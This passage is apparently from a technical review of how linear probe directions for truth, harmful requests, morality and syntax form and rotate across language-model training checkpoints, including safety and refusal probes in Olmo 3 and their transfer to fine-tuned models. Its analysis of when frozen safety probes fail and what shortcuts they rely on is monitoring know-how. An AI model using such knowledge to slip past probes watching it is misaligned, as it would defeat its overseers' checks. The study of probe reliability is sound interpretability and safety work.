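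Their first theorem has a short proof. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" in a context are f·(g(queen) − g(king)). Suppose these log-odds equal those of "woman" against "man" in every context that leaves gender open. The two difference vectors then have the same dot product with all those context vectors, so they are identical within the subspace that the context vectors span. The condition holds when concepts are statistically independent, but real concepts often aren't.

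Their second argument relies on training. When the context determines the gender, the word of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero, which a softmax can only approach if the dot products grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this part of the loss alone, with the context vectors fixed, turns all the token difference vectors for a concept towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference vector between contexts aligns with those between tokens. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1. LLaMA-2 showed the same kind of alignment, but much more weakly.

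This suggests that a direction should settle slowly as training goes on. For losses of this type, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so it falls by about a fifth between steps 10,000 and 143,000.

The theory also explains little about the middle layers, where researchers usually fit probes, because it treats each context vector as a free parameter instead of the output of a stack of layers. And the proofs assume gradient descent, while developers train nearly all language models with Adam, which scales the update of each weight separately. The choice of optimiser matters because a large enough model can reach the lowest possible loss in many ways, as *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) explains. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that in a simple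 classification problem, even a small rotation of the data usually leaves Adam with a worse boundary than gradient descent finds. Jiang and colleagues still got parallel differences when they used Adam in their simulations, so linearity seems fairly robust, but which direction the concept takes is less certain.

### Small steps can add up to a large drift

Xu and colleagues give a continuity theorem that limits how far an activation can move in one training step. Suppose the gradient's length is at most G, and changing the weights by a distance δ changes an activation by at most Lδ for some constant L. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then moves the weights by at most ηG and the activation by at most ηLG. For any small ε, a learning rate below ε/(LG) therefore keeps the activation's change per step below ε.

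Xu and colleagues reasonably use the theorem to justify starting each checkpoint's feature dictionary from the previous checkpoint's. But it does not show that directions are stable over a whole run, because the bound grows with every step. If each step changes an activation by at most 0.01% of its length, the total change over the 1,000 steps between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints is at most 10%, which can turn the activation by no more than about 6 degrees. Over all 143,000 steps, the bound is 14.3 times the activation's length, which is more than enough for a complete reversal, since that takes only twice the length. The theorem allows that, but it also allows a total change of about 4%, which is the expected result if the steps point in random, unrelated directions.

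The guarantee is even weaker for concept directions, because the gap between the two class means may be much shorter than the activations. If the gap is a tenth as long and each mean can move by 10% of an activation's length, the direction could reverse between neighbouring checkpoints without violating the bound.

Adam also weakens the guarantee, because it moves each weight by roughly η however small the gradient is. A step in a model with P weights can therefore have a length of about η√P. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that Xu and colleagues mainly studied, √P is about 20,000, which replaces G in the bound. The bound is still proportional to the learning rate, so a direction can move less per step late in a run, when the learning rate is low.

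### Rotations that leave the model unchanged

A transformer's layers read from the residual stream through some weight matrices and write to it through others. If we multiply everything the layers write by any rotation matrix Q, and everything they read by Qᵀ, the two cancel. The only other operation between a write and a read is normalisation. RMSNorm, which many recent models use, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. The rotated network therefore computes exactly the same function, as *SliceGPT* (2024) proves, but its activations are Qh instead of h.

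A refitted probe works just as well on the rotated network, and Procrustes alignment recovers the rotation Q. A frozen probe fails if Q is random. A 4,096-dimensional space can be rotated in about 8.4 million independent ways, none of which changes the loss. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) confirmed this on a trained model with 200 million parameters, whose test loss of 3.02 barely changed under random rotations.

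Normalisation complicates the symmetry but doesn't remove it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm, the older form, gives the direction (1, 1, …, 1) a special role because it also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Both forms usually multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, and a rotation mixes coordinates that have different weights. *QuaRot* (2024) first absorbs these weights into the next matrix, which makes the symmetry exact. Neighbouring matrices can absorb LayerNorm's subtraction in the same way. An equivalent rotated network therefore always exists, but its matrices are no longer plain rotations of the originals, and an optimiser may update the two networks differently.

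The loss doesn't determine the coordinates, so they depend on the starting weights and the optimiser. If we ignore the learned normalisation weights, the loss on every batch is the same for all rotated copies of a network, so a gradient step has no component along a pure rotation. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that if two networks start as rotated copies and see the same data in the same order, gradient descent keeps their outputs identical at every step. The random initialisation sets the coordinates, and the loss doesn't favour rotating the whole space. This removes one cause of shared drift but doesn't rule it out, because many changes to the function could together rotate most of the space.

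Adam breaks the rotational symmetry because its first step moves each weight by about η in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient is (3, 1), the step has equal components and points 27 degrees away from the line of steepest descent. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0), the step follows that line. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam treats two copies of a model alike only if they differ by reordering coordinates and flipping signs. Singh also trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function, but in each attention head one model's queries and keys were rotated relative to the other's. Under Adam, their outputs differed from the first step onward, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Under gradient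 descent, the pairs differed only by rounding error.

Adam also seems to affect the coordinates of the residual stream. In real models, a few coordinates have extremely large values, whereas a strong feature would usually be spread over all of them if the coordinates were arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues found that these outliers persisted when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. They then inserted a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The model trained just as well, and the outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates that the layers worked in. Adam was the most likely remaining explanation for the outliers.

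Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the optimiser's effect by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is 0 for a normal distribution, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with the other optimiser.

The model doesn't seem to need the special coordinates in its residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that training was no worse when they rotated only the residual stream. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter transformer worse after a random rotation of all its parameters, so the coordinates that help Adam are probably elsewhere in the network.

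Adam could both move concept directions and stabilize them. Its steps can include a component of pure rotation, so it may rotate the space while strong features settle onto particular coordinates. Once they have settled, the same coordinate-by-coordinate scaling might hold them in place, though none of these experiments tested that.

There is better evidence that shared training keeps two models' coordinates compatible. Averaging the weights of two models works only if their coordinates match. When Singh averaged Adam-trained pairs that had started as rotated copies, the loss rose by 0.052 nats, even after Procrustes alignment. Averaging copies that had shared a short stretch of early training did not raise the loss.

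Independent runs are much further apart. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch with Adam. Averaging their weights directly raised the loss by 4.35. Aligning the models first reduced this increase to 1.58 when the residual coordinates could only be reordered, and to 0.41 when they could be rotated freely. So although Adam favours the coordinate axes within each run, the axes of two runs aren't just reorderings of each other.

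### What each theory predicts for a frozen probe

| Theory | Frozen probe on a later checkpoint of the same run | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Toy truth model | Fails if fitted before the truth code appears, and keeps working if fitted after | The vector that carries the code stays fixed |
| Latent concepts | Works better the later it was fitted | The context vectors have almost stopped changing |
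| Continuity | Works over a short enough interval, with no prediction for a long one | The gap between the class means is large compared with the movement |
| Rotation symmetry | Has no reason to fail through pure rotation under gradient descent, with no clear prediction under Adam | The optimiser treats all directions alike |

Only the symmetry argument gives a firm prediction about separate runs. A probe trained on one run should perform at about chance on another, and an alignment map should restore its accuracy to the extent that the two models compute the same thing.

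In the toy truth model, tracking truth saves fewer bits when the data contains fewer falsehoods. Raising ρ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the maximum saving from 0.08 bits per sequence to 0.01. Continued pretraining on data with fewer falsehoods might therefore weaken a truth direction, and a frozen probe would then fail because the concept had become harder to read, even if the direction had not rotated. This is an extrapolation, since Ravfogel and colleagues did not change ρ partway through a run, but it could be tested quickly because training a single model took them at most half an hour.

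## Probes refitted at every checkpoint

The most direct way to follow a concept through training is to fit a new probe at each checkpoint and plot its accuracy. *Probing Across Time* (2021) did this for several types of knowledge in RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in masked words. Earlier probing work had compared finished models. The checkpoints for this study came from pretraining RoBERTa from scratch.

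In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers for five concepts, namely truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotyping and robustness. They used all 360 public checkpoints of Amber and fitted a separate classifier to the last token's activation at each of 32 layers, or 11,520 classifiers per concept. For every concept, accuracy rose early in pretraining, then fluctuated for the rest of the run, and was highest in the middle layers.

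The labels match the concept names only loosely. For example, the "robustness" probe separates ordinary sentences from copies in which 5% of the letters have changed case, so it detects odd capitalisation. Amber's checkpoints are also too far apart to date the early rise. They are about 3.5 billion tokens apart, and in models with more frequent checkpoints, some concepts are readable earlier than that in training.

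### Truth in Pythia-6.9B

Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model memorised its facts long before it separated true from false. To see whether a real model does the same, they examined 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each input joined four statements from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, and the first three were either all true or all false.

They took three measurements at the last statement. Memorisation is how often the model's top prediction for the final word was correct. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model's prediction of that word was after false statements than after true ones. The third measurement is how well a probe, refitted at each checkpoint, classified the surrounding statements as true or false from the activations.

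| Step | Probe AUROC | Memorisation | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.59 | 24% | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.65 | 44% | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 55% | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.36 |
| 40,000 | 0.76 | 73% | 0.33 |
| 60,000 | 0.80 | 77% | 0.42 |
| 80,000 | 0.80 | 82% | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.82 | 84% | 0.48 |
| 110,000 | 0.84 | 85% | 0.49 |
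| 130,000 | 0.78 | 86% | 0.57 |
| 143,000 | 0.83 | 88% | 0.52 |

The probe was no better than chance at step 1,000. By step 20,000, or 14% of the run, its score had risen about three quarters of the way from chance to its final value. Memorisation had also reached three quarters of its final value by then, so the long delay seen in the toy model did not appear. Ravfogel and colleagues still see a trace of two phases, because the entropy gap kept widening after memorisation had slowed. They suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training.

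The table has no error bars, and small movements in it probably mean little. An untrained network should score about 0.50, and a score of 0.38 suggests that sampling error, or the way the examples were split, can shift the AUROC by about 0.1. The dip to 0.78 at step 130,000 could easily be noise, but the overall rise is far too large to be noise.

The probe also measured the truth of a whole context rather than of a single statement. Several false statements in a row give a model more evidence than one does, so the model might represent the text as unreliable without representing each claim as false. These scores are therefore not comparable with those of probes trained on single sentences.

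### What an untrained network already provides

A refitted probe needs a baseline, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can sometimes separate examples using random features. The baseline for truth is low. When Bao and colleagues tested probes on a model with random weights, using statements about animals, the difference of means scored an AUROC of 0.58 and the other three probes scored at most 0.52.

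Statements about which class an animal belongs to are a demanding test. If every animal and every class appears in both true and false statements, no single word predicts the label, so the probe has to rely on whether the animal and the class belong together. A random network mixes the words' vectors but contains no information about which pairs are correct.

Probes for other concepts start higher, because a random network still gives each word its own vector and a probe can learn which words go with which labels. Pace and colleagues found that a probe for harmful requests had a high AUROC in an untrained network. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* reports that probes for six kinds of moral content scored between 62.5% and 75% at step 0, each in its best layer. Part of that is chance, since each test had only 16 sentences, which gives a standard error of 12.5 points, and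 picking the best of 16 layers raises the score further. The fair baseline for a trained checkpoint is therefore the untrained network's score on the same sentences, with the layer chosen the same way, rather than 50%.

### Moral words, sentiment and syntax in OLMo-2 1B

The same paper, by Reblitz-Richardson, uses 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps from initialisation to step 36,000, which is much denser than the Pythia table. These steps cover about 76 billion tokens, or 3.5% of the 2.2 trillion that the finished model was trained on.

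Reblitz-Richardson built four sets of minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only a word or two. The pairs for moral words swap a loaded verb for a neutral one, such as "betrayed" for "greeted". The sentiment pairs swap adjectives like "excellent" and "terrible", and the syntax pairs break the grammar, for instance by reversing two words. The fourth set, for compositional morality, uses words that are mild on their own. It pairs lying to one's parents to *protect* a younger brother with lying to them to *humiliate* him, so the moral difference depends on how the words combine.

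Each probe's input was the average activation over all the tokens in a sentence. The onset is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 0.70.

| Pairs | Onset (step) | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Compositional morality | 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
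| Syntax | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The last column comes from a simple classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains. It ranks the four sets in the same order as the onsets do, and on moral words and sentiment it passes the 0.70 threshold without a language model. So the onset at step 1,000 is weak evidence that the model had a moral concept by then. It mostly marks when loaded words became easy to separate from neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that onset order alone cannot show whether a concept is harder or its set has fewer verbal cues.

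Another reason the order of the last two sets is uncertain is that the compositional onset varies with how the data is split. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the compositional test with four random splits and found onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The syntax onset, measured with a single split, was 6,000, which is within that range.

A transfer test gives much better evidence about compositional morality. The pairs follow four patterns, differing in the motive for an action, its target, its consequence or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the patterns and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the contrasting words, so a probe that had only learned a list of words could not do well. Accuracy was 0.55 at initialisation, 0.67 at step 2,000 and about 0.82 from step 9,000 on. In the finished model it was 0.85, compared with 0.60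 for the words-only classifier.

On the transfer test, accuracy passed 0.70 by step 3,000, earlier than the onset at step 5,000 in the table. The measured onset therefore depends on the test and the threshold as well as on the model. The plateau of 0.77 may also be partly due to the method, because averaging over tokens blurs word order, and many of the syntax pairs differ in word order.

The number of labels matters too. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, a linear truth probe needed about 1,800 labels to get halfway from chance to the best score it could reach on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and about 100 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Early checkpoints plausibly behave like small models, though the paper did not test this. If they do, a probe trained on a few hundred sentences will find a concept at a later checkpoint than one trained on many thousands.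 Reblitz-Richardson's training sets had about 300 to 400 sentences.

### Fragility, and a problem of scale

Probe accuracy on moral words reached 0.94 by step 4,000 and hardly changed over the next 32,000 steps. To see whether anything was still changing, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much was needed to bring the trained probe's accuracy below 0.6. This amount is the critical noise, and a representation is fragile if its critical noise is low.

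A small calculation shows what this measure can add. Suppose the two class means lie at a distance m on either side of the probe's threshold, and the examples spread around them with standard deviation s. If we add noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate, accuracy becomes

Φ(m / √(s² + σ²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. It falls to 0.6 when the square root equals about 3.95m. With m = 1 and s = 0.25, the critical noise is 3.9. With m = 2, it is 7.9. Without noise, both probes are more than 99.99% accurate, so accuracy cannot tell them apart but critical noise can.

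The formula also shows that critical noise is a flawed measure, because it changes with the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 8 makes m, s and the critical noise eight times as large, even though the classes overlap exactly as much as before and accuracy is unchanged.

In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of an activation grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. Reblitz-Richardson found that the late layers tolerated up to 15 times as much noise as the early layers in raw units, but only about twice as much after each layer's activations were rescaled to the same typical size. Even that remaining gap might reflect differences in how evenly the activations spread over the available dimensions.

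Rescaling also removed most of the change over time. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 in raw units, which looks as if the representation became steadily more fragile. In rescaled units, it rose from 13.8 to 15.0. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling for comparisons between layers but considers raw units safe within a layer, even between checkpoints. However, the raw values fell in early, middle and late layers alike, so comparisons between checkpoints within a layer seem to need rescaling too.

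So the corrected measure changes little after accuracy levels off. The representation of moral words might really have settled by step 4,000, at least in how widely the classes were separated.

Fragility is more informative in a fine-tuning experiment from the same paper. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint at step 1,000 and trained it further on fables, on repeated moral claims such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. The three resulting probe accuracies were within one percentage point of each other, but the rescaled critical noise was 1.37 after the repeated claims and 1.75 and 1.87 after the other texts. This difference may not hold up, because the confidence interval for the gap between the fables and the repeated claims only just excludes zero.

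All of these results come from English sentences and one family of models. Reblitz-Richardson tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on moral words, but tested compositional morality only at 1 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the onsets would come in the same order in a larger model.

### Concepts that are readable before the model can express them

Some researchers use a model's answers, rather than a probe, to date when it learns a concept. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods can give different results early in training. The study tested whether Pythia models distinguish singular from plural subjects, using openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are", not "is".

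In Pythia-6.9B, a refitted probe on the final layer was close to perfect by step 512, while the model's choice between the two verb forms was at chance. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising nouns, because He and colleagues kept all prompts with the same noun on the same side of the train-test split. Probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, as did probes given random numbers.

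The gap arises because the model must also learn to convert its last activation into a score for each word. Each score is the dot product of the activation with that word's row in a matrix called the unembedding. The activations may separate singular from plural along one direction while the difference between the rows for "are" and "is" still points in a different direction.

He and colleagues also trained four models with 31 million parameters, three of which differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. They compared how well the probe and the model's output predicted how common the next word was. The gap between the two closed by step 2,048 with a slow unembedding and by step 1,024 at the normal and fast settings. The final losses were nearly the same, so the gap can close twice as late without much effect on how good the model eventually is.

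This affects the earliest rows of the Pythia-6.9B truth table, where memorisation is measured from the model's output and the truth score from its activations. At step 1,000, the model may have stored more facts than the 0.6% it could produce. The problem is probably small in later rows, because the unembedding changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600.

The result for subject number also shows how imprecise a label like "syntax" is. Subject-verb agreement was decodable at step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, while Reblitz-Richardson's syntax pairs took 6,000 steps in OLMo-2 1B. The models differ in size, and the probes read different parts of the text. The tasks also differ, since agreement depends on the number of a single noun, while the syntax pairs depend on whether a whole sentence is well formed.

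### Factual relations and how often words appear together

These curves show when a concept becomes readable, but not why. For factual relations, the timing seems to depend partly on how often the model has seen the facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument.

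Their method looks for a linear map where a probe would look for a single direction. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and o the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The method approximates everything the model does in between as

o ≈ Ws + b

where W is the average derivative of o with respect to s over eight examples of the relation, scaled by a constant. If the relation is linear in the model, the same W and b work for other musicians too.

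Merullo and colleagues scored each map by using it to edit the model. For example, they changed the activation for Miles Davis so that, according to the map, the answer should become "guitar", then checked whether the model predicted "guitar". They call the share of successful edits causality. They fitted new maps at each of eight checkpoints of OLMo-1B and eight of OLMo-7B, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and also in the fully trained 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each OLMo checkpoint, they counted the training sequences up to that point containing both the subject and object of a fact.

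Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of how often the subject and object appeared together. It correlated less strongly with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,100 times on average in GPT-J, 2,000 times in OLMo-7B and 4,400 times in OLMo-1B. (The paper's abstract swaps the GPT-J and OLMo-7B figures.) Relations above the threshold already had good maps at the earliest checkpoint, so how often the pairs appear together seems to matter more than the stage of training.

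This gives a rough way to predict onset dates. If the pairs in a relation appear together 20,000 times on average, spread evenly over OLMo-7B's 2 trillion training tokens, they reach the threshold of 2,000 after a tenth of the run. A relation whose pairs average only 2,000 appearances together reaches it at the end. A single onset date for "factual relations" would hide this difference.

Merullo and colleagues did not train models on altered data, so their evidence is correlational. Relations with frequent pairs, such as those involving countries, could be easier for reasons other than frequency. Some relations below the threshold had good maps, so the threshold is not a strict requirement.

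A model can also know most of the facts in a relation without having a linear map that works for all of them. Pairs of stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still answered 84% of the questions about them correctly when given a few examples, but the linear map's causality was only 44%. A failed linear fit at an early checkpoint therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

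### Dates for decodability only

A refitted probe's accuracy does not change when a concept direction rotates, and the other measures don't detect the rotation either. Critical noise stays the same because the added noise is equally large in every direction. Merullo and colleagues refitted the maps for factual relations at each checkpoint, so the maps rotate with the representations.

The curves therefore show when a concept becomes decodable, but not whether its direction stays the same. In Pythia-6.9B, AUROCs of 0.75 at step 20,000 and 0.83 at the end are equally compatible with one truth direction that became clearer, a direction that kept turning, or one cue replacing another. A change of cue is a serious possibility for moral language, where individual words separate the classes long before the probe can decode how they combine.

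He and colleagues have one result that bears on whether the directions themselves stay the same. They took Pythia-1B's activations at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and scored the verb forms with the unembedding from the end of training. Accuracy rose to 92.5%, from 80% with the step-1,000 model's own unembedding. So the activations already separated singular from plural roughly along the directions that the finished model uses. When He and colleagues first rotated the final unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible across the whole vocabulary, accuracy fell to 57%, because that rotation moved the relevant directions out of place. The 92.5% accuracy doesn't show that the early and late directions are identical, since a direction can differ considerably from its final orientation and still put most examples on the correct side.

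## Directions held fixed and tested at other checkpoints

The most direct way to test whether a probe can be reused is to apply it unchanged to other checkpoints. He and colleagues did this on a small scale when they scored activations from earlier checkpoints with the final unembedding. The fullest test is Pace and colleagues' study of harmful requests, an exploratory forum report on one layer of one training run. It gives most of its results as plots without exact values.

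### Harmful requests in Olmo 3 7B

The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset sorted by type of harm. Pace and colleagues used its seven most common categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each category had 1,000 training prompts and about 150 test prompts. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and were the same at every checkpoint. For each category, Pace and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 15 between its harmful prompts and the harmless ones. They computed an eighth direction, for general harm, using a balanced mix of all seven categories.

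Of the 39 checkpoints, 28 come from main pretraining. They are spaced every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000, every 10,000 up to step 100,000, and every 100,000 up to step 900,000. Main pretraining continued to step 1,413,814, so the sample has no checkpoints from the last 36% of that stage. Five more checkpoints come from mid-training and two from the long-context stage. The other four are the finished base model and three post-trained models: one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, one after training on preferences (DPO), and the final Instruct model.

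The similarity matrix has three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining together with the base model, and the three post-trained models. Cosines are high within each block and lower between blocks. The largest single shift in every category is between the base model and the SFT model, after which the directions barely change.

Other concepts show a similar break in Olmo models. The probe direction in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* rotated between the base model and SFT, then stayed almost fixed. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that removing the estimated refusal direction had almost no effect on the base model, which rarely refused anyway. At SFT the direction controlled refusal, and from then on it stayed closely aligned with the final direction.

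### How far a frozen direction transfers

Pace and colleagues took the general-harm direction from several checkpoints and computed each one's AUROC at all 39 checkpoints. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked well throughout pretraining but less well on the post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 (about 336 billion tokens into the run, or 6% of main pretraining) onward worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and the post-trained models. Directions from the post-trained models also worked on pretraining checkpoints from about step 80,000 onward.

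A direction from step 80,000 still works after SFT, even though SFT causes the largest shift in the similarity matrix. With a wide margin, as in the two-dimensional example of true and false statements, a fixed direction can classify most prompts correctly even after the model's own direction has rotated far from it. Suppose, using invented angles, that the direction from step 10,000 is 50 degrees from the base model's direction and 80 degrees from the SFT model's, while the direction from step 80,000 is 30 and 65 degrees away. With the margin in that example, the earlier direction would classify 99.5% of prompts correctly in the base model but only 76% after SFT, while the later one would still classify 95% correctly after SFT. A steady drift could therefore make transfer start working at step 80,000 without any special change there.

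*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested safety probes from base models on versions that developers had trained further on another model's outputs. If the gap between the classes keeps its length and only turns, the old probe should keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 87% for a 30-degree turn. In four model families, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, 6 to 16 percentage points more than expected from the angles. Part of the turn was probably in directions that do not affect the probe's score.

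In the transfer test, the direction from the untrained network did poorly at early checkpoints but, oddly, reached a high AUROC at later ones. An untrained network has no concept of harm, so this success must come from something else. Pace and colleagues think the direction picks up differences in wording, which remain detectable throughout training.

A single high score from the untrained network's direction could also be due to chance. Suppose that late in training one axis carries most of the variation between prompts, and that harmful and harmless prompts differ along it. Almost any vector has some component along that axis, so almost any vector will rank the prompts well if that component happens to have the right sign, or rank them well in reverse if it doesn't. The 20 runs with random labels fit this explanation, since their scores spread further from chance at late checkpoints. The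 fair baseline for a frozen direction at a late checkpoint is therefore the spread of scores from many random vectors at that checkpoint, rather than 0.5, which is only the middle of that spread.

### Shortcuts in the harmfulness data

Differences in wording between the two datasets, BeaverTails and Alpaca, are a serious problem for the whole study. When Pace and colleagues fitted directions at each checkpoint and tested them on held-out prompts from the same datasets, the AUROC was already around 0.9 near initialisation. The vocabularies differ enough that a linear direction can separate the datasets even in a random network.

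They tried several other test sets to remove such cues. First, they had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. They then borrowed test sets from an earlier study of probes for harmful requests. One paired harmful instructions from MaliciousInstruct with several sets of harmless prompts. Others paired each harmful request from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with a "cleaned" copy, which replaces the harmful content with harmless content but keeps the sentence structure. A further version used paraphrases of the cleaned copies.

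| Test set | AUROC at or near initialisation | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts | About 0.9 | Stays high |
| The same prompts, reworded | 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories, still near the maximum for violence and privacy | Sharp jumps during pretraining, high after SFT |
| MaliciousInstruct and harmless prompts | High at some early checkpoints | Irregular |
| AdvBench and HarmBench, with cleaned copies | Near chance | Rises fairly steadily |
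| The same, with paraphrased cleaned copies | High again early in training | Irregular |

In the last two rows, the early scores fall to about chance when the harmful and harmless prompts have the same structure, and rise again when paraphrasing makes the structures differ. So the directions respond to sentence form as well as to vocabulary. Only the cleaned copies give a curve consistent with a model gradually learning what harm is.

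The transfer test used the held-out BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts, the data that its authors trust least. A direction from step 10,000 that works at step 900,000 may be detecting harm at both checkpoints, or it may be detecting the difference between the two datasets. The cutoff at step 80,000 has the same problem. Scores on the reworded prompts also jumped around that step, for reasons that Pace and colleagues could not identify. Rerunning the transfer test on the cleaned copies would take little work, because it needs no new training and the directions are public.

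Pace and colleagues also fitted a truth direction at layer 15, using statements about cities. Its AUROC started low and rose quickly during pretraining, without the dips seen for harmfulness. They attribute the difference mainly to the datasets, since true and false statements about cities use much the same words. The AUROC may also have risen quickly because those statements are easy. The truth probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, which used another set of statements, were still far from their final accuracy after 10,000 steps of the same run. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, their error fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072 in the finished base model.

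Pace and colleagues refitted the truth direction at every checkpoint, so they do not show whether a direction from an early checkpoint still works at later ones. Qian and colleagues do not show this either for the classifiers they trained on Amber with the TruthfulQA (truth) and ToxiGen (toxicity) datasets. Testing those classifiers at other checkpoints without refitting them would need only the public checkpoints and the classifiers already trained.

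### The case for shared drift

Pace and colleagues infer that the harmfulness directions move because the whole activation space moves. They have three main reasons: the similarity matrices look alike in all seven categories, the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts move at the same times, and the relations between categories hardly change for most of pretraining.

The second reason comes from centroid drift, Pace and colleagues' measure of how far each class's average activation moves between neighbouring checkpoints. It has a large spike at the start and several smaller ones later, at the same checkpoints for every harmful category and for the harmless prompts. The lengths of the directions also follow a shared curve, changing sharply early in pretraining and then settling into a narrow range, with only small changes when a new training stage begins. The variance of the activations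 within each class falls by several orders of magnitude. Pace and colleagues conclude that early training sets the scale of the directions and that later training mostly rotates them.

All of this fits shared drift, but each piece of evidence has another possible explanation. Write a category's direction as

w(k) = μ(k) − μ(0)

where μ(k) is the average activation of harmful prompts in category k and μ(0) is that of the harmless prompts. If training adds the same vector to both averages, it cancels and the direction does not change at all. Two averages can also move equally far in different directions, which does turn w(k). So the synchronised spikes show *when* the model changed, but not whether the whole space turned.

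The matching similarity matrices are weaker evidence than they look, because every category is compared with harmless prompts from the same source. Each direction is therefore the sum of a shared part, which separates BeaverTails from Alpaca, and a smaller part specific to the category. Suppose the shared part is three times as long as each specific part and perpendicular to it. If the shared part stays fixed while every specific part turns by 90 degrees, the cosine between the old and new directions is still 0.90 in all seven categories, so the seven matrices could look nearly the same even if the categories had been completely reorganised.

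The angles between the category directions are better evidence of a rotation of the whole space, which would leave them unchanged. The cosine between each category and general harm changed sharply in the first few thousand steps, then stayed almost level for the rest of pretraining, as it would under a rotation. Violence and non-violent crime were close to general harm, and privacy was the farthest away. If all the angles and lengths stay the same, some rotation must carry the seven old directions onto the seven new ones. But seven directions span at most seven of the 4,096 dimensions, so that rotation might not describe what happened in the other 4,089.

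At SFT, the privacy and hate speech directions moved closer to the general harm direction. A pure rotation would preserve the angles between them, so the shift at SFT, the largest in the study, must include some stretching of the space or some concept-specific drift.

The shared-drift account still needs the alignment test that Pace and colleagues did not run. They also compared truth and harmfulness only by AUROC. If a similarity matrix for truth had shown the same blocks, shared drift would have been more likely. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* includes such a comparison. In all four model families, a direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction, so the turn was not specific to safety.

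*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested alignment on Pythia-70m. It took a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, from step 3,000 and applied it to activations from step 143,000. A score of 1 means the old directions reconstructed the later activations perfectly, and 0 means they did no better than a constant guess. The score was −0.86 without alignment and 0.73 with a learned rotation, so most of the drift in that model over nearly the whole run was shared. This makes shared drift more plausible in Olmo 3, but Olmo 3 has 100 times as many parameters and went through mid-training and SFT.

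### Steering the finished model with old directions

Pace and colleagues also steered the Instruct model with directions from six checkpoints, using coefficients between −2 and 2. Another language model judged whether the answers were refusals or incoherent. Half of the prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and the Instruct model refused about 31% of them without steering.

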